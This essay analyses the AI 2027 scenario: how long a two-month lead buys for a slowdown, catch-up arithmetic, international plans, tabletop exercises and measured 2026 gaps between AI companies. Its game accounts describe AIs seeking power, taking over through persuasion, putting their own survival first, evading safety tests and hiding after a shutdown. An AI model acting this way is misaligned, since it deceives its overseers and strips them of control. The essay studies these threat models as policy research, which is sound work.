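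A breakthrough in algorithms would be harder to guard against. If someone found a way to build superintelligence on modest hardware, counting chips would no longer be enough. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, one reader wanted to forbid researchers from sharing such ideas. Others replied that the plan already tries to slow algorithmic progress, and that if a very efficient method were known only to the two governments, each could use it without the other finding out. A reply under *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* adds that sudden leaps to using far less compute have been rare. That record is reassuring about human research but less so about a world with billions of expert-level AIs, and relying on it is the weakest part of the defence.

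The agreement might also come too late. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, before the president in the scenario takes office. He says events will probably move a bit faster than they do in the story.

### Whether the United States would accept a tie

Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that a common danger doesn't settle who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits or who gets the gains. The plan reasonably explains why China would agree, since China is losing the race and would benefit from an enforced tie. But that makes it harder to explain why the US would agree. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a post by a METR employee, says that full openness would require the US to give up a huge part of its lead. It predicts a more limited system built on outside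 auditors.

Kokotajlo replies that the lead is worth less than it seems. A country's nuclear weapons are very unlikely to go off by accident and can't easily make its president a dictator. But he thinks AIs would more likely than not turn on their makers under current conditions, and that whoever controlled them could end American democracy. A president who believed this would have good reason to trade the lead away. The scenario assumes America has such a president, while its portrayal of China is meant to be realistic, so it does little to show that a real president would agree.

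The authors put the chance of something like Plan A happening at 5 to 20%. Even if governments adopt it, Kokotajlo sees about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a chance of about 4 to 17% that the world follows the plan and avoids such a catastrophe.

Nate Soares of MIRI would prefer Plan S. In remarks that Zvi quotes, he says that people working on alignment with AIs would probably settle on wrong answers, though he thinks Plan A might produce evidence that persuades leaders to stop completely. The authors reply that a total shutdown would be unstable. Alexander notes that the nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years, while the START treaties between the US and Russia lasted for decades before they lapsed. This history is also a concern for the authors' own plan, which needs an agreement to last eleven years.

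Kokotajlo has since moved some way back towards a slowdown that the US begins alone. According to 80,000 Hours, he now thinks the US should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress depends largely on US progress, so a US slowdown would also slow China. If he is right, a leader could slow down for longer than its lead alone suggests.

### The scenarios compared

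The table leaves out Plan S, which is close to a complete stop, and Plan D, which is close to the "race" ending. Unless otherwise noted, "lead" means the leader's advantage at the time of the decision.

| Scenario or plan | Leader's lead | Closest rivals | Who decides | What happens to the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Two months | DeepCent | A committee of company leaders and officials | OpenBrain spends it on replacing Agent-4 |
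| AI 2027, race ending | Two months | DeepCent | The same committee | OpenBrain tries to keep it |
| AI Futures Project, multi-rival scenario | One month over US rivals and over six months over DeepCent, both at the start | NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, then DeepCent | The US President | DeepCent wipes it out by theft |
| AI 2040, Plan A | A few months | China | The US President, with China's agreement | The US trades it for about a decade of slower progress |
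| AI 2040, Plan B | A few months, plus whatever sabotage adds | China | The US President | The US spends it on modest regulation while fighting to extend it |
| AI 2040, Plan C | A few months | China | The US President | The US spends it on modest regulation |
| Greenblatt, Plan B | One to three years | Whoever is next | The US government | Developers spend it on safety work |
| Greenblatt, Plan C | Two to nine months | Whoever is next | The leading company | The company spends it on misalignment |

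## How much time the assumed lead buys

A slow rival can take more than two months to close a two-month lead, but a company that goes back to a weaker model, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027, immediately loses part of its lead. The scenario includes enough figures to check whether the slowdown fits into the time OpenBrain has.

### The lead by date

The table collects what AI 2027 gives for the two companies. From October 2027 the figures depend on the ending.

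| Date | DeepCent's lag | OpenBrain's multiplier | DeepCent's multiplier | Share of world AI compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 3–9 months (all competitors) | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Mid-2026 | About six months | 1.5 (early 2026) | Not given | China 12%, almost half of it for DeepCent |
| February 2027 | DeepCent steals Agent-2 | 3 (January) | Not given | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent |
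| August 2027 | Two months | 25 | 10 | OpenBrain 20%, DeepCent 10% |
| October 2027, before the vote | Two months | 70 (Agent-4) | Not given | OpenBrain 20%, DeepCent 10% |
| October 2027, slowdown ending | Not given | 20 (Safer-1) | Not given | OpenBrain 20%, DeepCent 10% |
| November 2027, race ending | Three months | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| December 2027, slowdown ending | None | Not given | Not given | OpenBrain 50%, DeepCent 10% |
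| February 2028, slowdown ending | Slightly behind | 200 | 150 | OpenBrain 50%, DeepCent 10% |

OpenBrain's American competitors are further back than DeepCent, the only rival close enough to affect the vote. In July 2027 they release models that nearly match what OpenBrain had in January, which puts them about six months behind.

The American lead in February 2028 is very small. OpenBrain's multiplier rises from about 70 in January, when Safer-2 matches October's Agent-4, to 200 in February. At that rate, going from 150 to 200 takes about eight days. OpenBrain has five times DeepCent's compute by then, and American cyberattacks are slowing DeepCent by 40%.

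### How the theft of Agent-2 shortened the lead

In mid-2026, Chinese intelligence thinks it can steal a model from OpenBrain, but perhaps only once, because OpenBrain would notice and tighten its security. China decides to wait for a better model instead of taking Agent-1 straight away, and steals Agent-2 in February 2027.

In AI 2027's account of the theft, someone with administrator access, who may be a willing helper or a victim of blackmail, lets the attackers into about 25 servers. The attackers copy around 4% of the model from each server, in a chunk of roughly 100 gigabytes that takes a couple of minutes to leave the datacentre. The active part of the operation takes less than two hours. China gets the model even though a copy of Agent-1 that monitors the company's network traffic raises the alarm.

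The theft of Agent-2 gives DeepCent a better model and speeds up its research, because Agent-2 can triple the pace of algorithmic progress at OpenBrain and can do similar work at DeepCent. DeepCent needs about a month to get the model running well on its mix of Chinese and foreign chips. The two companies then have nearly the same AI, but the gap opens again because OpenBrain has twice the compute.

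A rival that starts level and moves at half the leader's speed for six months ends up three months behind, but DeepCent is only two months behind in August. This may be partly because a spy at OpenBrain keeps passing research secrets to Beijing until the US government wiretaps the company's staff and catches him.

If DeepCent had stayed six months behind and progressed at half OpenBrain's speed, it would have needed a year to catch up with a paused OpenBrain. The theft of Agent-2 therefore took away most of the time OpenBrain could have used for a slowdown. OpenBrain closes many of its datacentres' fast outside connections only after the theft, although doing so is a small burden and would make a similar theft take over three months.

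### How long DeepCent needs to catch up

The catch-up time depends on how fast the rival covers ground that the leader has already covered:

catch-up time = lag ÷ (rival's speed ÷ leader's earlier speed)

AI 2027 gives DeepCent's lag and pace in August but does not calculate how much time the lead buys. DeepCent is two months behind and moving at half OpenBrain's speed, which suggests it would need four months to reach OpenBrain's August position. That estimate is probably too long, because OpenBrain was slower when it covered the same ground. Its multiplier rose from 10 in June to 25 in August, so its overall progress went from 5.5 to 13 times the normal rate. Half of 13 is 6.5, so DeepCent in August is slightly faster than OpenBrain was in June.

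OpenBrain averaged about 9.25 times the normal rate over those two months, so it made 18.5 months of ordinary progress. DeepCent would need 2.8 months to make the same progress at a steady 6.5 times the normal rate. If it also sped up as its models improved, as OpenBrain did, it would need about two months.

In the story, DeepCent stays two months behind OpenBrain from August to October, which supports the shorter estimate. The lag can hold steady only if DeepCent covers each stretch of progress about as fast as OpenBrain did two months earlier. The executives who assume a two-month lead gives them two months may therefore be nearly right, even though DeepCent is only half as fast as OpenBrain at any given moment.

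### Going back to Safer-1

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain's capabilities fall when it switches from Agent-4 to Safer-1, whereas all of the above assumes they stay the same. Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20. OpenBrain's multiplier was 10 in June and 25 in August, so if it grew by a steady percentage, it reached 20 in late July. The switch therefore sets OpenBrain back about two and a half months.

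In August, DeepCent is at OpenBrain's June level and needs a month and a half of OpenBrain's progress to match Safer-1. At half OpenBrain's speed, that takes three months, so DeepCent catches up in mid-November. This roughly agrees with the story, in which the gap is narrowing in November and has closed by December. The actual date could be a little later because Safer-1 keeps improving with more training. American cyberattacks and the precautions against them also slow DeepCent by about 25%, according to a note by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors.

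The two-month lag fits less well. If DeepCent is two months behind in October, it is at OpenBrain's August level, with a multiplier of about 25, while Safer-1's is only 20. By that measure, OpenBrain falls behind as soon as it starts relying on Safer-1. The difference could be due to rounding, but a company with a two-month lead that goes back two and a half months has no lead left. OpenBrain recovers only because it gets its competitors' compute in November.

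These calculations could well be off by a few weeks, because they assume that the multiplier grows smoothly and that each figure applies to the middle of its month. They also use the multiplier to measure how good a company's AI is, although two companies with the same multiplier would still move at different speeds if one had half as many chips.

### A lead of one month

The AI Futures Project's scenario with two strong American rivals gives OpenBrain a lead of only one month over them. The same formula gives these catch-up times if OpenBrain stands still:

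| Rival's speed relative to the leader's earlier speed | One-month lag | Two-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1 month | 2 months |
| About 70% | 1.4 months | 2.8 months |
| Half | 2 months | 4 months |

The top row is the most realistic for American rivals, because export controls don't limit the chips they can buy. OpenBrain spends October training Safer-1. By the time it finishes, a rival that was one month behind could have a model as good as Agent-4, which would put Safer-1 about two and a half months behind the rival's model. A company with a one-month lead could perhaps pause to investigate a suspect model, but it couldn't replace that model with a weaker one and stay ahead.

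### What the slowdown costs

In AI 2027, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors, slowing down delays superintelligence by four months, from December 2027 to April 2028. Most of the delay is the time OpenBrain takes to regain Agent-4's October level, which it does in January. It then needs about three more months to reach superintelligence, compared with about two in the race ending, where it has far less compute.

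OpenBrain could not have waited much longer. China's AIs are superhuman at everything by June 2028, at most two months after OpenBrain's. American cyberattacks account for much of that gap. If DeepCent runs at 60% of its normal speed from February to June, it makes 2.4 months of normal progress in four months. Without the attacks, it could have reached the same point in late April, around the same time as OpenBrain. The slowdown therefore depends on both the original lead and sabotage, which opponents of a pause had dismissed as extreme in October.

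### Where the speeds come from

The multipliers and dates draw on two research supplements to AI 2027. In the takeoff forecast, Kokotajlo and Lifland divide the path to superintelligence into three steps. For each step, they take the time humans alone would need and shorten it using a rising multiplier. They leave out increases in training compute.

The table lists their central estimates alongside the time each step takes in the race ending. The third column shows how long each step would take if research ran at the starting multiplier throughout, and how long it would take at the final multiplier.

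| Step | Human-only time and multiplier | Time at the starting and final multiplier | Time in the race ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best coder to best AI researcher | 4 years, 5 to 25 | 9.6 and 1.9 months | 5 months |
| Best AI researcher to one far beyond any human | 19 years, 25 to 250 | 9.1 and 0.9 months | 3 months |
| From there to superintelligence | 95 years, 250 to 2,000 | 4.6 and 0.6 months | 1 month |

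The story's dates all fall within these limits, so the arithmetic is consistent, but the inputs are much less certain. Kokotajlo and Lifland's 80% intervals run from 2.3 to 380 years of human research for the second step and from 2.4 to a million years for the third. The multiplier of 25 comes mostly from surveys that asked AI researchers about hypothetical situations. For the first step, four forecasts collected by the forecasting company FutureSearch have a median of 0.55 years, nearly twice Kokotajlo and Lifland's 0.3.

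The second step matters most for the branch, because Agent-4 is caught in the middle of it. At the top of the interval, 380 years of human research would take a year and a half even at a multiplier of 250, and fifteen years at 25. OpenBrain and DeepCent would then both have AIs like Agent-4 for a long time, so a four-month pause would be much less likely to decide which of them reached superintelligence first.

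The gap between the two companies comes mainly from compute. In *Compute Forecast*, Dean (2025) expects the world's stock of AI chips to grow from the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100s in March 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, because each year chips improve by a factor of 1.35 and production grows by a factor of 1.65. He expects the two or three largest AI developers to each have 15–20% of the total, while China's share stays at around 12% and becomes concentrated in one national project.

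Dean expects the leading company to use about 35% of its compute for experiments, which limit the speed of research, and only 5–10% to run the AIs that plan them. In the story, DeepCent has half of OpenBrain's compute and moves about half as fast.

So far, later data support the forecast of the leading company's compute. Dean estimated that OpenAI had about 460,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 and expected the leader's compute to grow 3.4-fold a year, which implies about 1.6 million a year later. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* that OpenAI had 1.7 million in 2025. It also finds that Google DeepMind was probably close to OpenAI in compute that year, whereas OpenBrain has no American rival that close.

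The Chinese half of the forecast is more disputed. A forum post, *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix*, argues that Dean's account of chip production almost ignores China's own chips, and that Huawei's new system could in principle rival Nvidia's within one to three years if cost didn't matter. The first claim is too harsh, since Dean counts Chinese production and expects those chips to stay about three years behind Nvidia's in quality. Cost is a serious objection to the second claim, because American companies were spending several times as much as Chinese ones.

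Even so, a modest error in DeepCent's assumed share of compute would change how much time the committee has. If DeepCent had 15% of the world's compute instead of 10%, and its speed rose in proportion, it would move at three quarters of OpenBrain's pace. The simple catch-up time would fall from 4 months to 2.7.

### If takeoff is five times slower or faster

AI 2027 says AI could plausibly improve up to about five times more slowly or quickly than it does in the scenario's 2027. In the race ending, going from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months, which could shrink to about eight weeks or stretch to almost four years.

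In the fast version, a rival two months behind would not yet have a superhuman coder when the leader reached superintelligence. The leader would have enough of a lead to pause but hardly any time to decide to, because the three months between Agent-4's arrival and superintelligence would shrink to less than three weeks. In that time, people would have to find the evidence, leak the memo, set up a committee and hold the vote.

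The slow version could make the slowdown either easier or almost impossible, depending on what causes DeepCent's lag. If DeepCent is behind because its research is slow, the lag might grow in proportion, from two months to ten, and people would have much more time to read the AIs' work and argue about it. But if the lag is the time it takes to steal or copy a new method, it might stay at two months. Realignment would still take longer, because AIs that speed up research less also do safety work more slowly. OpenBrain could then need fifteen months instead of three to get from Agent-4 to Safer-2, with a lead of only two months.

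A lead therefore has to be compared with the length of the takeoff. A two-month lead is more than a fifth of a nine-month takeoff but less than a twentieth of one that lasts almost four years.

### Criticism of the timelines model

The best-known technical criticism of AI 2027's models concerns a different supplement, the model that forecasts when the superhuman coder will arrive. In 2025 a computational physicist published a long critique of it after working through its code. One version of the model extrapolates the length of tasks AIs can complete until it reaches the length a superhuman coder would need to handle. One forecaster set that length at ten years of work and another at a month and a half.

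The critic objected mainly to the shape of the curve. Each forecaster gave about a 40% chance that every doubling in task length would come faster than the last. Such a curve can reach infinity in a finite time. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 40 months (4 ÷ 0.1). The critic argued that the evidence for this shape was thin, and that very different curves fitted the same few data points. The model also started from a task length of exactly 15 minutes, without accounting for the wide margin of error in the measurements.

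Lifland checked the critique for factual errors, accepted some of it and agreed to change the write-up, though he disagreed about method. In May 2025, AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* had already moved his dates somewhat later in response to earlier feedback. A note added to AI 2027 in July made the model's median a year and a half later. In December, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) replaced the old model and put the full automation of coding three to five years later. The new model is still sensitive to the same assumption. When one reader removed the speeding-up, automated coding didn't arrive until 2042.

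These objections mostly affect when a committee would have to vote. The critic did not examine the takeoff or compute forecasts, which determine how much a two-month lead is worth. But in a note to the scenario, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain that if the superhuman coder came later, they would also expect a longer takeoff, because slow progress up to that point would suggest that the later steps are hard too. Anyone persuaded by the critique therefore has reason to give more weight to a slow takeoff, in which a two-month lead may be much too short.

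The December revision also affects the size of the lead. It moved the dates back largely because it lowered the estimate of how much AI will speed up research before coding is fully automated. In the story, OpenBrain is ahead in 2026 partly because AI makes its algorithmic research 50% faster, a bigger boost than its competitors get. If the early boost is smaller, the leading project has less chance to extend its lead before takeoff begins, and more of that lead has to come from chips, people and secrecy.

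## What players choose in tabletop exercises

Tabletop exercises explore whether the leaders of a leading project would choose to pause by having people play those leaders. Arithmetic can be used to estimate how long the project could pause without losing its lead, but not to predict that choice. Players' accounts of these games describe several developments that AI 2027 leaves out, but contain very little information about how often the leading project slows down.

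### How an exercise works

In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler describes a game based on AI 2027. About a dozen people each played someone with influence over AI. One played the US President, another played his chief of staff, and a single player represented everyone who works on AI safety. A facilitator from the AI 2027 team guided the game. AI advanced at the pace the scenario forecasts, and the players decided how their characters responded. Each round took 30 minutes and covered a few months.

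Adler played the AI and began by rolling dice to determine its values. The roll produced an AI that wasn't evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. A different roll could have produced one that shared the other players' values.

Players have little time for the decisions in each round. If a round covers three months, they have about ten minutes for each month of the story. In AI 2027, everything from the leak to the vote happens in October, so players would have about ten minutes for all of it. A real committee would also be in a hurry, but it would have more time to question the safety team.

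The AI is the hardest part to play. Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than a real superintelligence's, and AI 2027 compares forecasting such an AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. If the person playing the AI proposes to win over a general or break into a datacentre, someone has to decide, with no experience to go on, whether a superintelligence would succeed. That ruling can determine the outcome of the game.

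### The AI Futures Project's games

AI 2027 credits its roughly 25 exercises with prompting more concrete thinking than is usual in discussions of AI. But the AI Futures Project does not seem to have published a tally of how those games ended, including how often the leader slowed down and what persuaded it to. Most public accounts come from individual players, who are limited in what they can reveal. At least one game was held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it.

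The most useful account comes from someone who played in two of the group's later exercises. The first exercise was similar to AI 2040's Plan A. In that game, the US government was much more worried about AI and much more competent than the player expects the real one to be. It led an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans won easily.

In the second game, called "Optimal China", China was the worried and competent side instead. It considered both an AI catastrophe and American dominance unacceptable. The people playing the companies, Europe and the safety community behaved as they expected the real ones to, and this time the AIs won easily.

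The player attributes the difference to what each country could do without a deal. The US could keep racing and probably win, if it accepted some risk of an AI takeover. China would therefore accept almost any American offer that gave it a share of the future. When China wanted the deal, the US was ahead and didn't care much about the risk, so China had nothing to offer it. China couldn't even get support from economic partners such as Brazil, which were afraid to oppose the Americans.

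The US in the second game was in much the same position as in AI 2027's race ending and was just as unwilling to make a deal. This makes it easier to believe that the President would refuse China's offer in that ending.

But these are only two games, and China may have failed partly because of how one person played it. The second game started about nine months before superintelligence, so if its rounds also covered three months each, China had only three turns. Kokotajlo thinks China could have pushed harder for an agreement early on, and would like to play again to see whether that works.

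The first game is also weak evidence about what a real leader would choose. The US government slowed down because the exercise gave it a President who wanted to. The result supports the view that a long pause helps if the leading country wants one, but a committee like OpenBrain's would still have to be persuaded to pause.

### How the AIs won

In the second game, the labs never got the kind of warning that OpenBrain gets about Agent-4. Their AI sought power but kept to certain ethical limits. The labs' safety tests were mostly for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI would have avoided anyway, so they didn't reveal that it was misaligned. Without evidence against the model, a company has no reason to hold a vote on slowing down.

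The AIs relied heavily on persuasion, and the player concluded that an AI could effectively take over this way before it was superhuman at it. Once AIs are good enough, everyone with power needs an AI adviser to keep up, and the AIs can use any conflict between people to get what they want. Even a model that follows its Spec could become dangerous, because the people it advises might rewrite the Spec to suit it. Much of this result depends on real AIs being as persuasive as the ones in the games, and the player isn't sure they will be.

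In one exercise, a power struggle at an American lab raised a problem that AI 2027 gives little attention to. The AIs followed a Spec modelled on OpenAI's real one. They put principles such as human rights first, and then obeyed the system prompt, an operator's standing instructions to a model. Physical control of the computers therefore mattered a great deal, because whoever had it could write those instructions. Copies of the same model with different system prompts also came into conflict. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's committee votes on whether to use Agent-4, but in a crisis like this one, its decision would take effect only if the people operating the computers carried it out.

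At another point, missiles destroyed datacentres and with them much of the world's computing power. This made Taiwan's factories, which produce most advanced chips, even more important. Suppose they normally add 3% to the world's stock of chips each month, and the attacks destroy 70% of that stock. A month of production then equals 10% of what remains (3 ÷ 30). A project that owed its lead to its existing chips could quickly lose that lead.

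Surprises like this are one of the main benefits of the games. Lifland told AXRP that he and his co-authors probably put too few drastic events into AI 2027. An author writing alone has to choose to include a missile strike, but in a game any player with missiles can order one.

### A shutdown that came too late

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a game whose players included well-known AI thinkers and current or former government officials. The AI misbehaved so openly that nobody could miss the warning, and the players shut it down worldwide and unplugged the servers. They still lost, because locking everything down took a few months and by then a very intelligent AI was hiding on a few computers.

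The players predicted the defeat rather than acting it out. In a discussion at the end, they largely agreed that the AI would probably outmanoeuvre everyone else and gain power, perhaps by hacking or manipulating people.

Even so, the game raises a problem for Lifland's explanation of why Agent-4 doesn't try to escape. An escaped model falls behind only while companies keep building better ones. After a worldwide shutdown, an escaped AI would have very little computing power, but it would also have no stronger AI to compete with. It could wait without being overtaken, so a long pause is much safer if it begins before any model can escape.

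### Intelligence Rising

Intelligence Rising is an older game about an AI race. Players act as governments, mainly those of the US and China, and as AI developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. In 2024 its facilitators published lessons from 43 games they had run over four years, totalling almost 200 hours of play.

The facilitators describe races between the players as destabilising and regard international cooperation as crucial to avoiding a catastrophe. In the games, countries repeatedly made agreements and had difficulty keeping them intact. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, as it does in AI 2027. Unexpected crises could also change a game dramatically.

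These lessons make it less plausible that people at OpenBrain would dismiss a treaty so quickly. Players in Intelligence Rising considered agreements often enough that the facilitators singled them out. But agreements are also hard to keep, which could be a problem for Plan A.

The facilitators based their findings on their experience of running the games, so they can report which outcomes recurred but not how reliably. They may also remember a dramatic collapse better than a dull agreement that held. Players could race or cooperate, but the game was not designed to test how a company would react to circumstantial evidence against its best model.

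### Exercises for governments

RAND, a US policy research organisation, runs a large series of exercises called "Day After AGI" (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can). Players act as the committee of senior officials that advises the US President on national security. They face an immediate crisis, discuss the options their staff present, and recommend what the President should do. Another participant plays the National Security Advisor and leads the discussion.

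Rich Girven reports that the team ran 52 two-hour games in about a year, using nine scenarios. The games totaled more than 1,400 player hours, or around 13 people per game. Girven says the aim is to prepare governments, not to predict what will happen. A game that exposes a missing plan is therefore useful even if the crisis is unlikely.

The Robot Insurgency scenario is probably the closest of these to AI 2027's branch point. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes it on the basis of four games. The officials have to respond to a cyberattack by rogue AI agents. This is a much clearer warning than OpenBrain's committee gets, since the AIs have already done harm. The officials also don't run the company that built the AIs. They might quickly demand a shutdown in that situation and still hesitate over noisy test results from a model that was keeping their own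 country ahead.

Other exercises focus on the rival. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six games of a scenario called Two Moonshots. In *Responding to the Unknown*, an exercise from April 2025, players faced the prospect of AGI in China. They represented bodies such as the CIA, the State Department and the Chinese government, and had to decide how far to trust incomplete intelligence and what response would be proportionate. Officials would face a similar problem in AI 2027, where the case against slowing down depends on DeepCent being exactly two months behind. If that estimate were off by a month, the US lead would be one month or three.

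*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials playing cabinet ministers. These players are closer to real decision-makers than the participants in most games, but their countries don't have the leading project, and in AI 2027 they have no vote on whether it slows down.

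### How much the games can show

People who spend an afternoon playing a game about AI takeover are probably more interested in the danger than most executives or politicians. They can also vote to stop Agent-4 without giving up a fortune or risking an election, which should make slowing down easier in a game than in reality. But racing has no real consequences for them either, and some players may keep going just to see what happens. It's hard to know which effect is stronger.

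The organisers' assumptions can change the results even if the players' choices stay the same. Suppose a dice roll makes the AI hostile in 70% of games, and hostile AIs win half of those games. AIs then take over in 35% of all games. If the organisers lower the odds of a hostile AI to 30%, the figure falls to 15%. Neither number would be a good estimate of the real risk, because nobody knows what the odds should be.

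The games and AI 2027 are also not independent of each other. The scenario drew on games run by its own team, and later games borrowed its pace of progress. In the Optimal China game, the leading company began with 20% of the world's AIs, the same as OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power before the vote. When a game like this ends much as AI 2027 does, it shows that other people can get from the same assumptions to the same ending, but it isn't independent evidence for either. Surprises are more informative. If players start with the scenario's assumptions and the AI escapes before the shutdown, or nobody finds any evidence against the AI, the scenario may be missing something.

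Better records would help, but only to a limited extent. If the leader had slowed down in 10 out of 25 games (an invented result), the rate in similar games could plausibly be from about 23% to 59%, even if every game were independent. Organisers could learn more by running the October vote many times with the same evidence and different leads. If players stopped Agent-4 with a twelve-month lead but kept using it with a two-month lead, that would be evidence that the size of the lead affects the decision, even if real leaders were less willing than players to stop in both cases.

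## Measured leads and the pauses of 2026

In 2026, companies had to decide whether to stop their models, a choice that has no real consequences for players in a tabletop exercise. By then, researchers had measured how far apart the leading companies were. AI 2027's guess about China's lag has held up well so far, but its prediction that a single American company would dominate has not.

### How often the top position changes hands

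Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top position has changed hands 17 times since February 2024, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks.

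These figures measure how long each model stays in the lead, not how long each company does or how large the lead is. If OpenAI replaces its own leading model with a better one, the index records a new leader, so a company can stay ahead for longer than any of its models.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives September 2026 scores of 166 points for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, and 162 for OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol. In Epoch's comparison of open and closed models, a gap of 8 points corresponded to a lag of four to six months, depending on the test. At that rate, OpenAI's 2-point lead over Anthropic would be four to six weeks. That lead was well within the margin of error. Epoch's range for GPT-5.5, for example, runs from 3 points below its score to almost 8 above.

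The order also depends on the task. Astra set a record in mathematics, but in software engineering it scored 164 to Fable 5.1's 167. In AI 2027, a lead matters because AI speeds up AI research, so the company at the top of a general index wouldn't necessarily take off first.

Public scores also leave out unreleased models. In AI 2027, OpenBrain's best internal model is often at least a few months ahead of what the public can use. Lifland told AXRP that a closer race would probably shrink this gap. The gap would not disappear, so a company could be further ahead or behind than its released models suggest.

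### How far behind China is

Every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months over that time, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14.

Epoch AI also estimated how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed ones. The best open-weight models in early 2026 came mostly from Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Z.ai. For each day from January 1 to May 28, Epoch AI found the last date on which the world's best model was not clearly better than that day's best open-weight model. The lag averaged four months, up from three in the years before.

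The "not clearly better" test is generous, because an open-weight model passes if it beats the older leader in as few as 5% of simulated reruns of the scores. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. Epoch thinks its estimate may still be too short, because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed laboratories don't always release their best work.

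Hacking ability shows a similar gap. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute put two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind on cyber tasks. In October, Epoch estimated a gap of six to seven months, also on cyber tasks alone.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gives a wider range. He writes that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. He knows his company's unreleased models, but he has a commercial interest in how people see the race.

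AI 2027 put DeepCent about six months behind in mid-2026, which fits these measurements well. At the time of the vote, the lead is two months, much shorter than any Epoch has measured, but AI progress is much faster by then. According to the earlier estimate, OpenBrain makes about 18.5 months of ordinary progress between June and August 2027. DeepCent is therefore further behind in capability in August 2027 than Chinese models have been at any time since 2023.

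China may also have more chips than official sales figures show. Epoch found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The difference is consistent with smuggling, but trade statistics often disagree for other reasons.

### One company or several

A researcher at MIRI objected early on to AI 2027 lumping the American companies together as OpenBrain. He thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic were close to one another, and that it was very wrong to put the leader's competitors three months or more behind. He also expected them to stay close, because researchers change employers and talk at parties, companies publish results, and spies steal secrets.

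The scenario forecast that the gaps would widen instead, because the company with the best AI could use it to build the next one faster. That works only if the leader's AI is much more useful than everyone else's. As an invented example, suppose AI lets the leader move at twice the ordinary speed and a rival at 1.9 times. After a year, the leader has gained only 1.2 months of ordinary progress on the rival, or about 18 days at the leader's own pace.

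In reply to the objection, one author said that the race was closer than he had realised and that he had changed his mind about this part of the scenario. He still thought one dominant company was a reasonable guess. He said OpenAI had stumbled, and in a few years regression to the mean, the tendency of unusual results to be followed by more typical ones, could again give one company a lead of a couple of months.

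OpenBrain's two-month lead is believable, since it isn't much more than the four to six weeks OpenAI may have had in September 2026. GPT-4's one-year lead now looks like the exception, and Lifland told AXRP that OpenAI had it mostly because it began using far more compute before its competitors did. The order of OpenBrain's rivals is harder to defend. In the scenario, its American competitors are about six months behind and DeepCent only two, while the real American companies are weeks apart and China is months behind.

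Lifland gives a mostly practical explanation for the choice. When the team began writing in early 2024, OpenAI seemed to be ahead, and they assumed it would stay ahead. Close to publication, the race looked tighter, but changing the number of companies would have meant rewriting the whole story. He now expects a close race and thinks the team could have foreseen it if they had guessed that no single company would get most of the compute.

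He thinks more competition would make the companies trust one another less and race harder, but each could also check the others' power. That protection could fail if the government backed one company, which could then probably crush rivals whose models were nearly as good.

### Whether the story is on schedule

In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its AI 2027 scenario and found that events were moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In the scenario, 30 months pass between April 2025 and the committee's vote. At 65% of the pace, that would take 46 months, and the vote would come in February 2029.

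The overall grade relies mostly on measures such as benchmark scores and datacentre construction. The grade for how much AI speeds up AI research, which matters most for takeoff, was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland say this figure is easy to misread because they now think they overestimated how much AI was already helping in early 2025, and the grade measures progress from that overestimate.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the scenario had started with a progress multiplier of 1.2 and a forecast of 1.5 a year later, but the real multiplier rose from 1 to 1.25. Measured from 1.2, the increase is 0.05 instead of the predicted 0.3, which gives a grade of 17%. Measured from the real starting value of 1, the increase is 0.25, or 83% of the prediction.

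Some of the grades improved within months. The leading companies' revenue passed what AI 2027 predicted, and their valuations, which had been growing at 44% of the predicted pace, were about on track with the $1 trillion the scenario gives for April 2026.

Compute is slightly ahead of the forecast. Dean expected the computing power added each year to be about 2.2 times the previous year's, counting both chip production and quality. Epoch found that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

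According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026), METR reported in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast. If that figure covers overall progress, it is close to the speed-up AI 2027 gives OpenBrain for January 2027. If it covers only algorithmic research, it falls between the scenario's multipliers for early 2026 and January 2027. This is one study of one company, but it suggests the 65% grade may already be too low.

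### What the companies' models did

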